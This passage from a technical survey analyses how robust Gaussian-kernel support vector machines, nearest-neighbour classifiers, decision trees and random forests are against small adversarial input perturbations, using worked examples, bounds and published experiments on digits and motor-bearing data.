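which can never exceed √2. At γ = 10, inputs 0.1 apart are 0.44 apart in feature space, inputs 0.5 apart are 1.35 apart, and inputs 5 apart are 1.41 apart. The last pair is ten times as far apart as the second among the inputs but only 4% further apart in feature space. As Fiedler (2023) points out in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, a kernel's distance generally takes no account of any distance already defined on the inputs. In addition, the point on the flat boundary closest to Φ(x) usually does not correspond to any input, so an attacker cannot take the shortest route.

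### From the margin to a guaranteed radius

To get a guarantee for the input itself, we convert a perturbation δ into a movement in feature space. The constant b cancels when we subtract the two scores:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Fiedler's short proof that kernel functions cannot change faster than their norm allows uses the same step. Inserting the feature-space distance gives

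|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖√(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)).

Since 1 − exp(−t) is at most t, the right side is at most ‖w‖√(2γ)‖δ‖. The decision cannot change until the score has moved by |f(x)|, so it is safe against every perturbation shorter than

|f(x)| / (‖w‖√(2γ)).

Suppose f(x) = 1, ‖w‖ = 4 and γ = 0.5. Then √(2γ) = 1 and the radius is 1/4 = 0.25. Solving the version with the exponential gives 0.252, so the simplification reduces the radius by less than 1% here.

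As with nearest neighbours, a fixed radius allows less change per feature as the number of features d grows. But experimenters often choose a smaller γ for data with many features. If γ shrinks in proportion to 1/d while the score and ‖w‖ stay the same, the change per feature that is guaranteed not to alter the prediction does not depend on d.

For the six sensor machines at γ = 10, with weights of 1 and b = 0, ‖w‖ is 2.98. The seventh machine's score of 1.41 gives a guaranteed radius of 0.106, which is longer than the shift of 0.05 in both readings. The smallest harmful change has length 0.159. The guaranteed radius is smaller because it assumes the input can move exactly along w in feature space.

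### Two opposed effects of γ

If ‖w‖ and the score stay fixed, a larger γ shrinks the guaranteed radius, and quadrupling γ halves it. This is because a narrower kernel lets the score rise and fall over shorter distances. But changing γ also moves the boundary, though not necessarily closer to the input.

Suppose two support vectors have equal weights and lie 0.4 and 0.5 from an input. The nearer one contributes exp(0.09γ) times as much as the other, which is about 2.5 times at γ = 10 and 8,100 times at γ = 100. If all the weights are similar and b is 0, the nearest training point eventually outweighs all the others combined as γ grows, and the machine gives the same answers as a single-nearest-neighbour classifier.

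At the other extreme the machine becomes a linear classifier. When γ‖x − xᵢ‖² is small, the kernel is close to 1 − γ‖x − xᵢ‖². Training also forces Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ to be zero, which cancels the terms in ‖x‖² and leaves

f(x) ≈ 2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ + constant.

The table shows both effects for the seventh machine, with all six weights kept at 1 and b at 0.

| γ | Score | ‖w‖ | Guaranteed radius | Actual smallest change |
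| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 | 2.02 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 2.98 | 0.106 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.170 |

At γ = 1 the score is nearly linear and the guaranteed radius is nearly exact. At γ = 100 the guaranteed radius is almost zero, but the decision is about as hard to change as before, and the actual radius matches the 0.170 for one nearest neighbour. A small guaranteed radius at large γ is therefore poor evidence that a support vector machine is fragile. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, narrower kernels were harder to attack.

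### What the constant b does far from the data

The comparison with nearest neighbours fails when b is not zero. Far from every support vector, all the kernel terms approach zero, so f(x) approaches b. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that the region a Gaussian support vector machine labels positive is bounded if and only if b is negative. If b is positive, every sufficiently remote input is labelled positive, whatever the label of its nearest training point. A small perturbation cannot change such a label, but the label is determined by b and gives no information about the input.

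"Far" depends on γ, and with a very narrow kernel even typical new inputs are far from the training data. Suppose there are 60 healthy and 40 faulty training machines, all far apart relative to the kernel's width, and C is large enough not to limit the weights. Training then gives b = 0.2, a weight of 0.8 for each healthy machine and 1.2 for each faulty one. Near an isolated faulty machine, the score is 0.2 − 1.2exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to that machine. The model predicts "faulty" only when d is less than 1.34/√γ, which is 0.134 at γ = 100 and 0.013 at γ = 10,000.

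An attacker can therefore make a faulty machine look healthy by moving its input a short way into empty space, even if no healthy machine is nearby. At γ = 100, an input 0.10 from its faulty neighbour needs a move of only 0.034. It is very hard to change the classification of healthy inputs in empty space. Robust accuracy averaged over both classes could hide this difference.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, describe the limiting case, a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. The classifier then labels every input outside the training set with the sign of the bias term b. Almost no perturbation can change that label, but the test error can be as high as 50%.

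### Regularisation as protection against perturbed training data

The guaranteed radius grows as ‖w‖ shrinks, and ordinary training already penalises a large ‖w‖. Xu and colleagues show that this penalty, known as regularisation, is equivalent to a form of robust training. They start with a linear classifier and an adversary who can move the m training points by δ₁, …, δₘ, as long as the lengths of these moves add up to at most c. Minimising the total shortfall under the worst such moves is the same problem as minimising

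c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢf(xᵢ), 0)

on the original data.

Moving a training point by δᵢ raises its shortfall by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so a total movement of c across all points adds at most c‖w‖ to the total shortfall. The adversary reaches this maximum by applying all of this movement to one misclassified point, whose shortfall is already positive and so rises throughout the movement. Replacing the c‖w‖ term with the usual penalty on ‖w‖² gives the same classifiers for a suitably adjusted C.

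However, the equivalence gives less protection than it may seem to, because the adversary has a single budget for the whole training set. With 1,000 training points and c = 0.5, the adversary can move one point by 0.5 or every point by 0.0005. An attacker at test time can move every input by 0.5. Protecting against a move of 0.5 in every training point at once could require a penalty as large as 500‖w‖, which would probably make the classifier's output nearly constant.

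With a kernel, the adversary moves the points Φ(xᵢ) in feature space instead of the inputs. An input change of length r moves a point in feature space by at most √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)), so a machine that withstands all feature-space movements up to that size also withstands all input changes of length r. However, some of those movements could not be produced by any input change. According to an appendix to the paper, the two kinds of disturbance are equally harmful for kernels that decrease with distance. The sensor example contradicts this. A feature-space movement of the size that corresponds to an input change of 0.109 can bring the seventh machine's score to zero, but no input change shorter than 0.159 does so.

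The proof also requires training data that no flat boundary can separate, because the adversary relies on a misclassified point. A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points. When the data are separable, Xu and colleagues note, the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Yadav and colleagues add that the paper offers no experimental evidence of robustness and that the feature-space approach is often over-conservative.

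Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, extend the link between regularisation and robustness to a much wider range of models. Their adversary changes the distribution of the data by a limited amount, measured by how much of it moves and how far.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, remove the shared budget. Each training point may move by up to ρ in feature space, whatever happens to the others. For squared error, the worst-case loss has an exact formula,

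(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ plays the part of ‖w‖. This is at least as large as the loss from any input change whose feature-space movement is no longer than ρ. The same reasoning applied to a support vector machine's loss gives max(1 − yf(x) + ρ‖w‖, 0), so a training point avoids a penalty only if its score on the correct side reaches 1 + ρ‖w‖.

The protection can reduce accuracy on unperturbed data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on the abalone regression task and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Ordinary kernel ridge regression scored 0.57 on unperturbed data and −0.16 when an attacker could move every feature by 0.1. Training with ρ = 0.1 raised the score under attack to 0.30 but lowered the score on unperturbed data to 0.38. With ρ = 0.01, the scores were 0.56 on unperturbed data and 0.18 under attack.

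### Guarantees from the local slope

The product ‖w‖√(2γ) limits the slope of the score everywhere, including places that the attacker cannot reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use only the slope near the input. For two classes, let L(R) be the steepest slope of f within distance R of x. Their guaranteed radius is

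max over R of min(|f(x)| / L(R), R).

The second term is needed because L(R) covers only slopes within R. A larger R allows a larger radius but may include steeper slopes, so the method searches for the R that best balances the two. For the seventh machine at γ = 10, the global limit on the slope is 13.3, but the steepest slope within 0.148 is about 9.5. Using this lower value raises the guaranteed radius from 0.106 to 0.148, close to the actual 0.159.

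The gain from using a local limit instead of a global one can be larger when a classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between them, as a robust classifier should be. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the two kinds of limit for neural networks with one hidden layer and found local guarantees up to about eight times as large as the global ones.

Finding the steepest slope is easy with two features but hard with hundreds. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared slope at a location z is a sum over all pairs of training points,

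4γ² Σᵣ Σₛ βᵣβₛ⟨z − xᵣ, z − xₛ⟩ exp(−γ‖z − xᵣ‖² − γ‖z − xₛ‖²),

where βᵣ = αᵣyᵣ in the two-class case. The paper limits each pair's term separately, using the worst location for that pair within distance R, and adds up the limits. No single location is worst for every pair, so the total is too high and the guaranteed radius too small. It is also slow to compute, since 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion ordered pairs.

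On handwritten digits, the guarantees for kernel classifiers were weaker than those for neural networks. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute this mainly to the loose limit on the slope, so the weaker guarantees do not show that the kernel classifiers were easier to attack. Other researchers have since developed formal verification methods specifically for support vector machines.

Hein and Andriushchenko also question whether ‖w‖ is the right quantity to penalise. With a Gaussian kernel, ‖w‖ depends on the slope of the score and also on its higher derivatives, which they argue are irrelevant to robustness. They instead penalise the squared differences between the gradients of the class scores, averaged over the training points. On the digits, kernel classifiers trained this way had a lower test error than those trained with the standard penalty, and the attack in the paper needed larger input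 changes to make them misclassify.

### Is linearity what makes a classifier fragile?

Goodfellow and colleagues give a more general reason to expect kernel machines to resist small perturbations. They argue that neural networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models, in which tiny changes to many features add up. Designers choose nearly linear units because they are easy to train, but with such units, moving an input in a harmful direction keeps changing the score at a steady rate, even far from the training data. A radial-basis unit, like the Gaussian kernel, responds only near a centre, so its output fades to zero as the input moves away.

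The paper tested this on handwritten digits with a gradient-sign perturbation of ε = 0.25. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the perturbed digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79%. A network of maxout units, which are piecewise linear, got 89.4% wrong with 98% confidence. A shallow radial-basis network got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence in the mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 61% on unperturbed digits.

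The paper calls radial-basis networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when they misclassify perturbed inputs. This helps only if the system can reject low-confidence predictions. It doesn't help a support vector machine that reports only the sign of its score, because scores of 0.01 and 1.41 produce the same answer. The radial-basis network's robust accuracy on the digits was still below 50%.

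Linearity may also explain why perturbations transfer between models. If different models learn similar weights from the same data, a perturbation that makes one misclassify an input should have the same effect on the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the two shallow models on perturbed digits that the maxout network had misclassified. The linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the network 54.6% of the time, and the radial-basis network did so 16.0% of the time. Part of that gap arose because the two models had different error rates. Among the digits that each shallow model also misclassified, the figures were 84.6% and 54.3%. A Gaussian support vector machine might therefore withstand perturbations computed on a neural network better than a linear model would, but it might not resist a direct attack equally well. Its advantage should shrink at small γ, where the machine becomes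 linear.

Kantchelian and colleagues object that linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are extremely non-linear, yet on the digits in their study they were even easier to fool than neural networks. Fragility depends on how much the output can change over a short distance. For a Gaussian support vector machine, the score can change by at most ‖w‖√(2γ) per unit of distance, which is a useful limit only when the score is large by comparison. A tree has no such limit because its output changes in jumps.

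## Theory: why trees and forests can change abruptly

A jump in a tree's output matters only if a small change to the input can cause it. This depends on where training places the split thresholds and, in a forest, also on how many trees the same change can affect.

### The boxes of a single tree

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box of inputs, because every test on the path to it limits one feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write the box as (l₁, r₁] × … × (l_d, r_d], where some limits may be infinite. To move an input x into the box, an attacker must raise feature t by l_t − x_t if it is too low, or lower it by x_t − r_t if it is too high. The largest of these changes is the L∞ distance to the box. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class is the distance to the nearest box with a different class,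 and a single pass through the leaves can find it.

For example, suppose a tree first tests whether the first sensor reading is at most 0.50. If it is, the tree tests whether the second reading is at most 0.80; otherwise, it tests whether the second reading is at most 0.32. The table gives the four leaves and their distances from an input at (0.46, 0.30).

| Leaf | Class | Changes needed | L∞ distance |
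| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first ≤ 0.50, second ≤ 0.80 | healthy | none | 0 |
| first ≤ 0.50, second > 0.80 | faulty | second +0.50 | 0.50 |
| first > 0.50, second ≤ 0.32 | healthy | first +0.04 | 0.04 |
| first > 0.50, second > 0.32 | faulty | first +0.04, second +0.02 | 0.04 |

Raising only the second reading past 0.32 has no effect, because that test is not on the input's path. Raising only the first reading past 0.50 sends the input to another leaf, but that leaf is also labelled healthy. Raising both readings past these thresholds changes the decision. A perturbation can change the decision only if it crosses a threshold on the input's path, but even a tiny perturbation can do this. For example, an input at (0.4999, 0.40) is classified as faulty if its first reading rises by just over 0.0001.

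### How training chooses a threshold

Standard training sorts the values of a feature and tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. Google's *Exact splitter for binary classification with numerical features* gives the example of neighbours 8.5 and 8.7, which produce a threshold of 8.6. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes the same rule for random forests. The score for each threshold depends only on the order of the values, so it is the same whether the gap between neighbours is 0.002 or 0.5.

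The midpoint is the safest place within a gap because it is equally far from the training points on either side. But training can choose a narrow gap even when the classes are far apart. Suppose the first reading is 0.49 for every healthy machine and 0.51 for every faulty one, while the second reading is 0.50 for healthy machines and either 0.10 or 0.90 for faulty ones. The classes always differ by 0.40 on the second reading, but separating them by that reading takes two tests. Training can choose the first reading instead because it needs only one threshold, at 0.50.

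Standard training therefore splits on the first reading, and a change of just over 0.01 can change the tree's decision for any of these machines. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same data withstands changes of up to 0.19 in both readings. A tree with thresholds of 0.30 and 0.70 on the second reading would withstand changes of almost 0.20. More data from the same three groups would not make the standard tree more robust, because the best first split would stay the same.

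Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give a similar example with ten points. The most accurate split classifies 80% of them correctly, but an attacker who can move every point slightly can reduce its accuracy to zero. A split on the other feature keeps 70% accuracy under the same changes. Their training method accounts for such changes when choosing thresholds.

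A tree can be robust even though it divides the input space into boxes. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, consider data with d features between −1 and 1, where points of different classes differ by at least 2r in some feature. They prove that a tree of depth at most 6d/r can classify every training point correctly by cutting each feature into narrow bins. If the bins have width w, and each empty box takes the class of the nearest training point, the triangle inequality implies that no L∞ change smaller than r − w/2 alters the decision on a training point. With narrow bins this is close to r, the most that any classifier can guarantee for two points of different classes exactly 2r apart.

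But such a tree can be very large. In the paper's worst case, the data are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the class depends on whether the number of positive coordinates is odd or even. Any tree with 60% accuracy must have a size of at least 0.1 × 2ᵈ, which is about 105,000 for 20 features. This data set is also hard for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which would need nearly every corner in the training set.

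### Why moving every feature at once can defeat a forest

Consider a forest of three trees, each testing one feature of the input x = (0.49, 0.31, 0.72). An attacker shifts every feature by 0.03 in the harmful direction.

| Tree | Condition for a healthy vote | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₁ ≤ 0.50 | 0.49, healthy | 0.52, faulty |
| 2 | x₂ ≤ 0.33 | 0.31, healthy | 0.34, faulty |
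| 3 | x₃ > 0.70 | 0.72, healthy | 0.69, faulty |

Changing all three features turns the forest's vote from 3–0 healthy to 3–0 faulty. Changing only one feature by 0.03 flips one vote, so the forest still classifies the input as healthy by 2–1. An L∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so the other two can change by the same amount without exceeding it. A gradient-sign perturbation can therefore cross thresholds in many trees at once.

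To change the decision here, the attacker has to flip two votes, which takes an L∞ change of just over 0.02. More generally, if every tree tests a different feature and all the trees agree, the smallest L∞ perturbation that changes the forest's decision is the median of the smallest perturbations that change each tree's decision. Voting therefore compensates for the most fragile trees but can't make such a forest more robust than its median tree.

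Voting helps much more when the changes to all features count towards the size of a perturbation than when only the largest change counts. Suppose a forest has 101 trees that each make one split, all on different features, and the input is 0.02 from every threshold. Flipping the 51 votes needed for a majority takes a change of 0.02 in L∞ but 51 × 0.02 = 1.02 in L1, and the attacker has to alter at least 51 features.

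The attacker doesn't need perfect knowledge of the forest. Suppose 70 of the 101 trees have thresholds within the budget. Choosing the signs at random flips 35 votes on average and reaches the majority of 51 only about once in 10,000 attempts. If a surrogate instead gives the right sign for each feature with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the average rises to 56 votes and the attack succeeds about 95% of the time. The sizes of the surrogate's gradients don't affect whether these trees' votes flip, so the gradient-sign formula loses nothing useful by discarding them.

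Real trees test several features, and different trees often test the same ones, which can make voting more or less effective against perturbations. It is more effective when flipping different trees' votes requires opposite changes to the input. For example, if one tree changes its vote when x₁ rises above 0.50 and another when x₁ falls below 0.48, no single input can flip both. An attacker can only reach a combination of leaves whose boxes overlap.

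Voting protects a forest less against small perturbations when many trees rely on the same narrow gap. In the example with three groups of machines, suppose each node of a forest can use only one randomly chosen feature. About three-quarters of the trees still test the first reading on a healthy machine's path, so raising that reading by just over 0.01 changes the majority vote.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) studies "large-spread" forests, which keep different trees' thresholds on the same feature far apart so that a small change to one feature can affect at most one tree's tests. These forests are usually more robust than ordinary ones and only somewhat less accurate. An L∞ attacker can still affect several trees by changing many features at once.

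### What the theorem about separated data covers

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri derive their guarantee for nearest neighbours on r-separated data from a more general theorem about classifiers that take a weighted vote of the training points. Suppose an attacker can move an input by up to a distance a, and chooses the move that maximises the total weight of training points more than b from the moved input. The theorem requires this weight, averaged over inputs and training sets, to approach zero for every b greater than a, so that distant points have almost no influence on the decision.

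Kernel classifiers satisfy this condition if the kernel's width shrinks to zero as the data accumulate and its value falls off fast enough that K(cx)/K(x) approaches zero at large distances x for every c > 1, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. Classifiers can fail the condition if the kernel stops falling. In one of the paper's examples, 10% of the data lie at −1, 90% lie at +1, and the kernel is constant beyond a certain distance. Once the kernel is narrow enough, the classifier weights every training point equally for an input at −0.7 and assigns it to the class at +1, although the other class is much closer.

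These kernel classifiers take a vote in which the weights depend only on distance, whereas a support vector machine also has trained weights αᵢ and a constant b. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is robust on separated data.

The paper contrasts both methods with histograms. A histogram classifier halves any cell with too many training points along every feature, then labels each final cell by majority vote. Empty cells get a default class, −1. In the paper's counterexample, positive inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 and negative ones between 0.5 and 1. With enough data, the cell from 0.25 to 0.5 exists but stays empty, so the classifier labels it negative. A change of 0.1 can move positive inputs above 0.15 into this cell, which limits robust accuracy at that radius to 80%.

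The robust accuracy of histograms on the two noiseless crescents approached 50% as the training set grew. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri suggest that smaller cells left more empty space, which gets the default label, close to positive inputs. A support vector machine can fail similarly if its constant b determines the class in empty space.

We can conclude little about trees from the theorem, even though trees, like histograms, divide the input space into boxes. The theorem requires weights that do not depend on the training labels, but a tree uses those labels to choose its thresholds. A tree's leaves also contain training points, so it needs no default class for empty boxes. On the counterexample above, standard training would put a single threshold near 0.375, giving perfect robust accuracy at radius 0.1.

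Trees can still fail on separated data because of how they choose gaps. The three groups of machines are r-separated for any r below 0.20, yet the standard tree has zero robust accuracy at ε = 0.02, however many training examples it has. The histogram result has a different cause, so it does not prove this failure.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) extends the comparison to classes that may overlap. Nearest-neighbour classifiers converge to a robust counterpart of the Bayes classifier if and only if k grows faster than log n. Suitable kernel classifiers also converge to it, but there is again an example in which histograms do not.

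### Glitches in tree ensembles

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a particularly abrupt kind of change. A glitch consists of three close inputs that differ in only one feature, with the model's output rising and then falling, or falling and then rising, as that feature increases. One example comes from a boosted-tree model that uses measurements of cell images to estimate whether a breast tumour is malignant. The three inputs differ only in the mean number of concave points on the cell boundaries, which is recorded on a small numerical scale.

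| Mean concave points | Estimated likelihood of malignancy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05069 | 80% |
| 0.05259 | 29% |
| 0.05390 | 71% |

With a cut-off of 50%, an increase of 0.0019 changes the classification from malignant to benign, and an increase of 0.0032 changes it back. Three oncologists agreed that this was an anomaly. However, the example sets the standard error of the cell radius to −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The model's output is constant within each box, so a non-negative value might give the same results, but the example alone does not show that a real patient could be affected.

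Glitches can also mislead an experimenter. A gradient-sign perturbation can jump over a narrow region where the model is wrong, so a larger ε may appear less harmful than a smaller one in the same direction.

A glitch requires at least two thresholds on the same feature between the outer inputs. The paper says they must belong to different trees, but a single tree with both thresholds can produce the same oscillation. For example, the robust tree's prediction for the three groups of machines changes from faulty to healthy and back as the second reading rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and all three answers are correct. An oscillation is suspicious when it happens over a much shorter distance than the data justify.

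Chandra and colleagues measure this abruptness by dividing the smaller of the two jumps by the distance between the outer inputs. If a model's score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the result cannot exceed L/2. The support vector machine trained on the six machines at γ = 10 has a slope of at most 13.3, so its limit is about 6.7, while trees have no such limit.

The researchers found glitches in almost all of the 15 boosted models they examined. They also searched around sampled test inputs in ten of these models and found 177 glitches and 5,440 cases in which a small change altered the predicted class, so most abrupt changes were not glitches.

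Some of those 5,440 cases reflect the training data. For a standard diabetes-prediction model, 349 of 352 cases had training examples of both classes within the search distance. For a robustly trained web-spam detection model, none of the 461 cases had both classes nearby, and 333 had nearby training examples from only one class. These cases are stronger evidence than the glitches alone that a tree ensemble can change its prediction where the training data don't justify the change. The study covers only boosted trees, so it doesn't show that random forests do this equally often or that nearest-neighbour classifiers do it less.

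### Is discontinuity the cause?

A common explanation for the fragility of trees is that their outputs are discontinuous. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use this to explain why a random forest lost 73 percentage points of accuracy under perturbations computed on a neural network. They argue that attackers can easily exploit the sharp boundaries that thresholds create, while the smooth surfaces of neural networks require larger changes. Chandra and colleagues also attribute the fragility to discontinuities, which they say feed-forward neural networks do not have.

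Jumps in a classifier's decisions are not enough on their own to make it fragile. Nearest-neighbour decisions also jump at the borders between regions, yet nearest neighbours have robustness guarantees on separated data.

A continuous score does not guarantee robustness. The sign of the continuous score 0.5 − x₁ gives the same decisions as a tree with a threshold of 0.5 on the first feature, so the smallest perturbation that changes the decision is the same for both. Robustness depends on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and smoothness helps only if it keeps that distance large.

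A nearest-neighbour classifier compares distances that include every feature, so classes that are far apart leave a wide margin between those distances. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and the gap in that feature can be narrow even when the classes are far apart. This difference can make a tree much more fragile than nearest neighbours, but it doesn't imply that it always will.

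Using few features can also protect a tree. Changes to features that it does not test have no effect, and small changes to several features do not add up as they do in a squared distance. Yang and colleagues calculated the exact smallest perturbations in L∞ that changed a prediction, and these were larger for single trees than for one nearest neighbour on seven of nine data sets. For images of 1s and 7s, compressed to 25 features, the averages were 0.123 for the tree and 0.070 for one nearest neighbour. On Australian credit applications, the tree's average was lower, at 0.070 compared with 0.151 for one nearest neighbour.

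## Experiments with perturbations transferred from a neural network

Theory does not determine how the classifiers rank in robustness, because the ranking depends on where the data lie and on the thresholds set during training. The simplest way to compare them experimentally is a transferred attack, which gives every classifier the same inputs, altered to mislead a neural network. Researchers have tried this on handwritten digits, motor bearings, photographs and network traffic, and the ranking has varied.

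### Handwritten digits

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues trained five classifiers on 50,000 digits: a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and nearest neighbours. They made perturbed test images for each classifier and recorded how many of them each of the five got wrong. For the network they used a gradient-sign perturbation with ε = 0.25.

The decision tree did worst, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on which classifier the perturbations came from. The neural network did best, with error rates from under 1% to 38%, and nearest neighbours also held up well against perturbations made for other methods. A majority vote of all five classifiers gave only limited protection, since it was still wrong on 44% of the images made for logistic regression.

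However, the perturbations computed on the network were about eleven times as large in L1 as those computed on the tree, so images made for the tree were a much milder test. The error rates also include images that a classifier got wrong without any perturbation, which inflates the rates of the less accurate classifiers most. The support vector machine was linear and misclassified 91% of the images made for logistic regression. That is unsurprising because both methods draw flat boundaries, and the result is not evidence about support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel.

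In a companion test, Papernot and colleagues trained five copies of each classifier on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the images that fooled one logistic regression also fooled another, and the rate between neural networks was at least 49%. Images that fooled one decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier fooled another of the same kind less often, and the paper suggests that this could be because these methods have no gradient. In the comparison between different methods, however, the tree was the most vulnerable classifier and nearest neighbours were among the most resilient, so the lack of a gradient is not much protection in itself.

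Two years later, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared nearest neighbours with two published neural networks, one ordinary and one with robust training at ε = 0.3. They computed gradient-sign perturbations on each network and tested nearest neighbours on the same perturbed images. Nearest neighbours did far better than the ordinary network, roughly matched the robust one up to ε = 0.3, and beat it at larger ε. At ε = 0.5, nearest neighbours classified 78% of the images correctly and the robust network 39%. With an iterative attack instead of the single-step one, nearest neighbours still scored 78%, while the robust network scored 0%.

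The comparison favoured nearest neighbours, because each network faced perturbations aimed at it and nearest neighbours did not. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also ran the reverse test, moving each digit away from stored examples of its own class and towards those of other classes. These images fooled nearest neighbours but not the robust network. Some of them had started to look like a different digit, so it is debatable which classifier was wrong. Most people would read one of them as an 8, for example, but the network labelled it 0 with 91% confidence.

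The 78% figure cannot be the worst-case robust accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of up to 0.5 per pixel can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. Any classifier gives that square a single label, so its worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot exceed the share of images showing the most common digit, which is roughly a tenth.

The bisecting-plane argument explains how nearest-neighbour classifiers can withstand such a large change. Without clipping, a shift of 0.5 in all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 14, far above the average smallest harmful change of 1.49. But if the signs of the shift are unrelated to the line between the competing stored images, its component along that line is only about 0.5.

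A test on artificial data supports this account. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two concentric circles, one for each class, in spaces with up to 500 more dimensions than the circles. In the largest space, 93% of the gradient-sign perturbations computed on a neural network pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle that the input came from. With so many unused dimensions, most perpendicular directions lead towards neither class. Nearest neighbours classified the perturbed points almost perfectly. But they would have done so against nearly any attack of that size. The circles were 2 apart and densely sampled, so the earlier theorem covers almost every change shorter than 1.

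### Motor bearings

The bearing study by Habibollahi Najaf Abadi is the source of the order described at the start, in which nearest neighbours and the kernel machine withstood perturbations better than trees and forests. It uses Case Western Reserve University's vibration recordings of a motor with either healthy bearings or a fault in the rolling elements ("ball"), the inner race or the outer race. The study cuts the recordings into 0.1-second windows and summarises each with twelve features. Ten describe the shape of the signal over time, including its root-mean-square value and its kurtosis, a measure of how often it takes extreme values. The other two are the height and frequency of the largest peak in its spectrum.

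The surrogate, a neural network with three hidden layers, was trained on 40% of the 21,751 windows. Another 20% supplied the inputs for the gradient-sign perturbations, and the remaining 40% were used to train the classifiers. Every classifier, including a smaller neural network, was therefore tested on perturbations computed on a different model, which makes this comparison more even than the one on digits.

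The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of windows assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of windows in a class that are assigned to it). A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | F1, unperturbed | F1 at ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.95 |
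| Decision tree | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The last row counts against the idea that abrupt thresholds explain the order. Quadratic discriminant analysis fits one bell-shaped distribution to each class, so its score is a smooth function of the features, yet it lost far more than the forest. Correlated features may be the reason. For example, when a signal's mean is close to zero, its root-mean-square value and standard deviation are nearly equal. Any departure from such a regularity has a strong effect on the method's score, and a perturbation of 0.05 can cause such a departure.

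The forest's low score comes largely from one class. The next table counts the errors of three classifiers at ε = 0.03.

| True class | Random forest | Decision tree | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball fault | 5 of 1,639 | 36 of 1,639 | 6 of 1,639 |
| Inner-race fault | 181 of 1,644 | 197 of 1,636 | 18 of 1,644 |
| Outer-race fault | 21 of 410 | 7 of 404 | 35 of 410 |
| Normal | 498 of 658 | 0 of 672 | 0 of 658 |
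| All | 705 of 4,351 | 240 of 4,351 | 59 of 4,351 |

The forest misclassified 498 normal (healthy-bearing) windows, all as ball faults, and these make up 71% of its errors. On faulty windows, the forest was wrong 5.6% of the time and the single tree 6.5%, so the forest did worse overall only because it mistook healthy bearings for ball faults. The practical harm was mostly false alarms, since the forest labelled only three faulty windows as normal.

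One possible cause is that many trees rely on the same narrow gap, the weakness of voting described earlier. If most of the forest's trees separated normal windows from ball faults by small differences in a few features, a shift of 0.03 could flip a majority of their votes at once. The single tree may have used a wider gap. The single tree's class totals differ slightly from the forest's, so the two results must come from different random splits of the data. Repeating the experiment over many splits would show whether the forest's confusion is typical or specific to one training run.

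### Did overlapping windows help nearest neighbours?

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi does not say whether the 0.1-second windows overlap. Without overlap, 21,751 windows would need more than 36 minutes of recording, including nearly 14 minutes with ball faults. If the recordings are shorter than that, some windows must overlap.

If a new window starts every 0.02 seconds, consecutive windows share 80% of their readings and have nearly identical features. A training set of 40% of the windows, chosen at random, then has a 64% chance of containing at least one of the two windows next to a given test window. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore often compare a perturbed window with a near-copy of the original. Near-copies make the distance to the nearest stored example of the same class very small, which widens the guaranteed radius. A tree gains less from them, because extra training points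 on one side of a gap do not widen the gap.

Windows that don't overlap could cause a milder form of the same problem, since many come from the same bearing under the same load. A fairer test would hold out whole recordings, ideally from bearings that don't appear in the training set.

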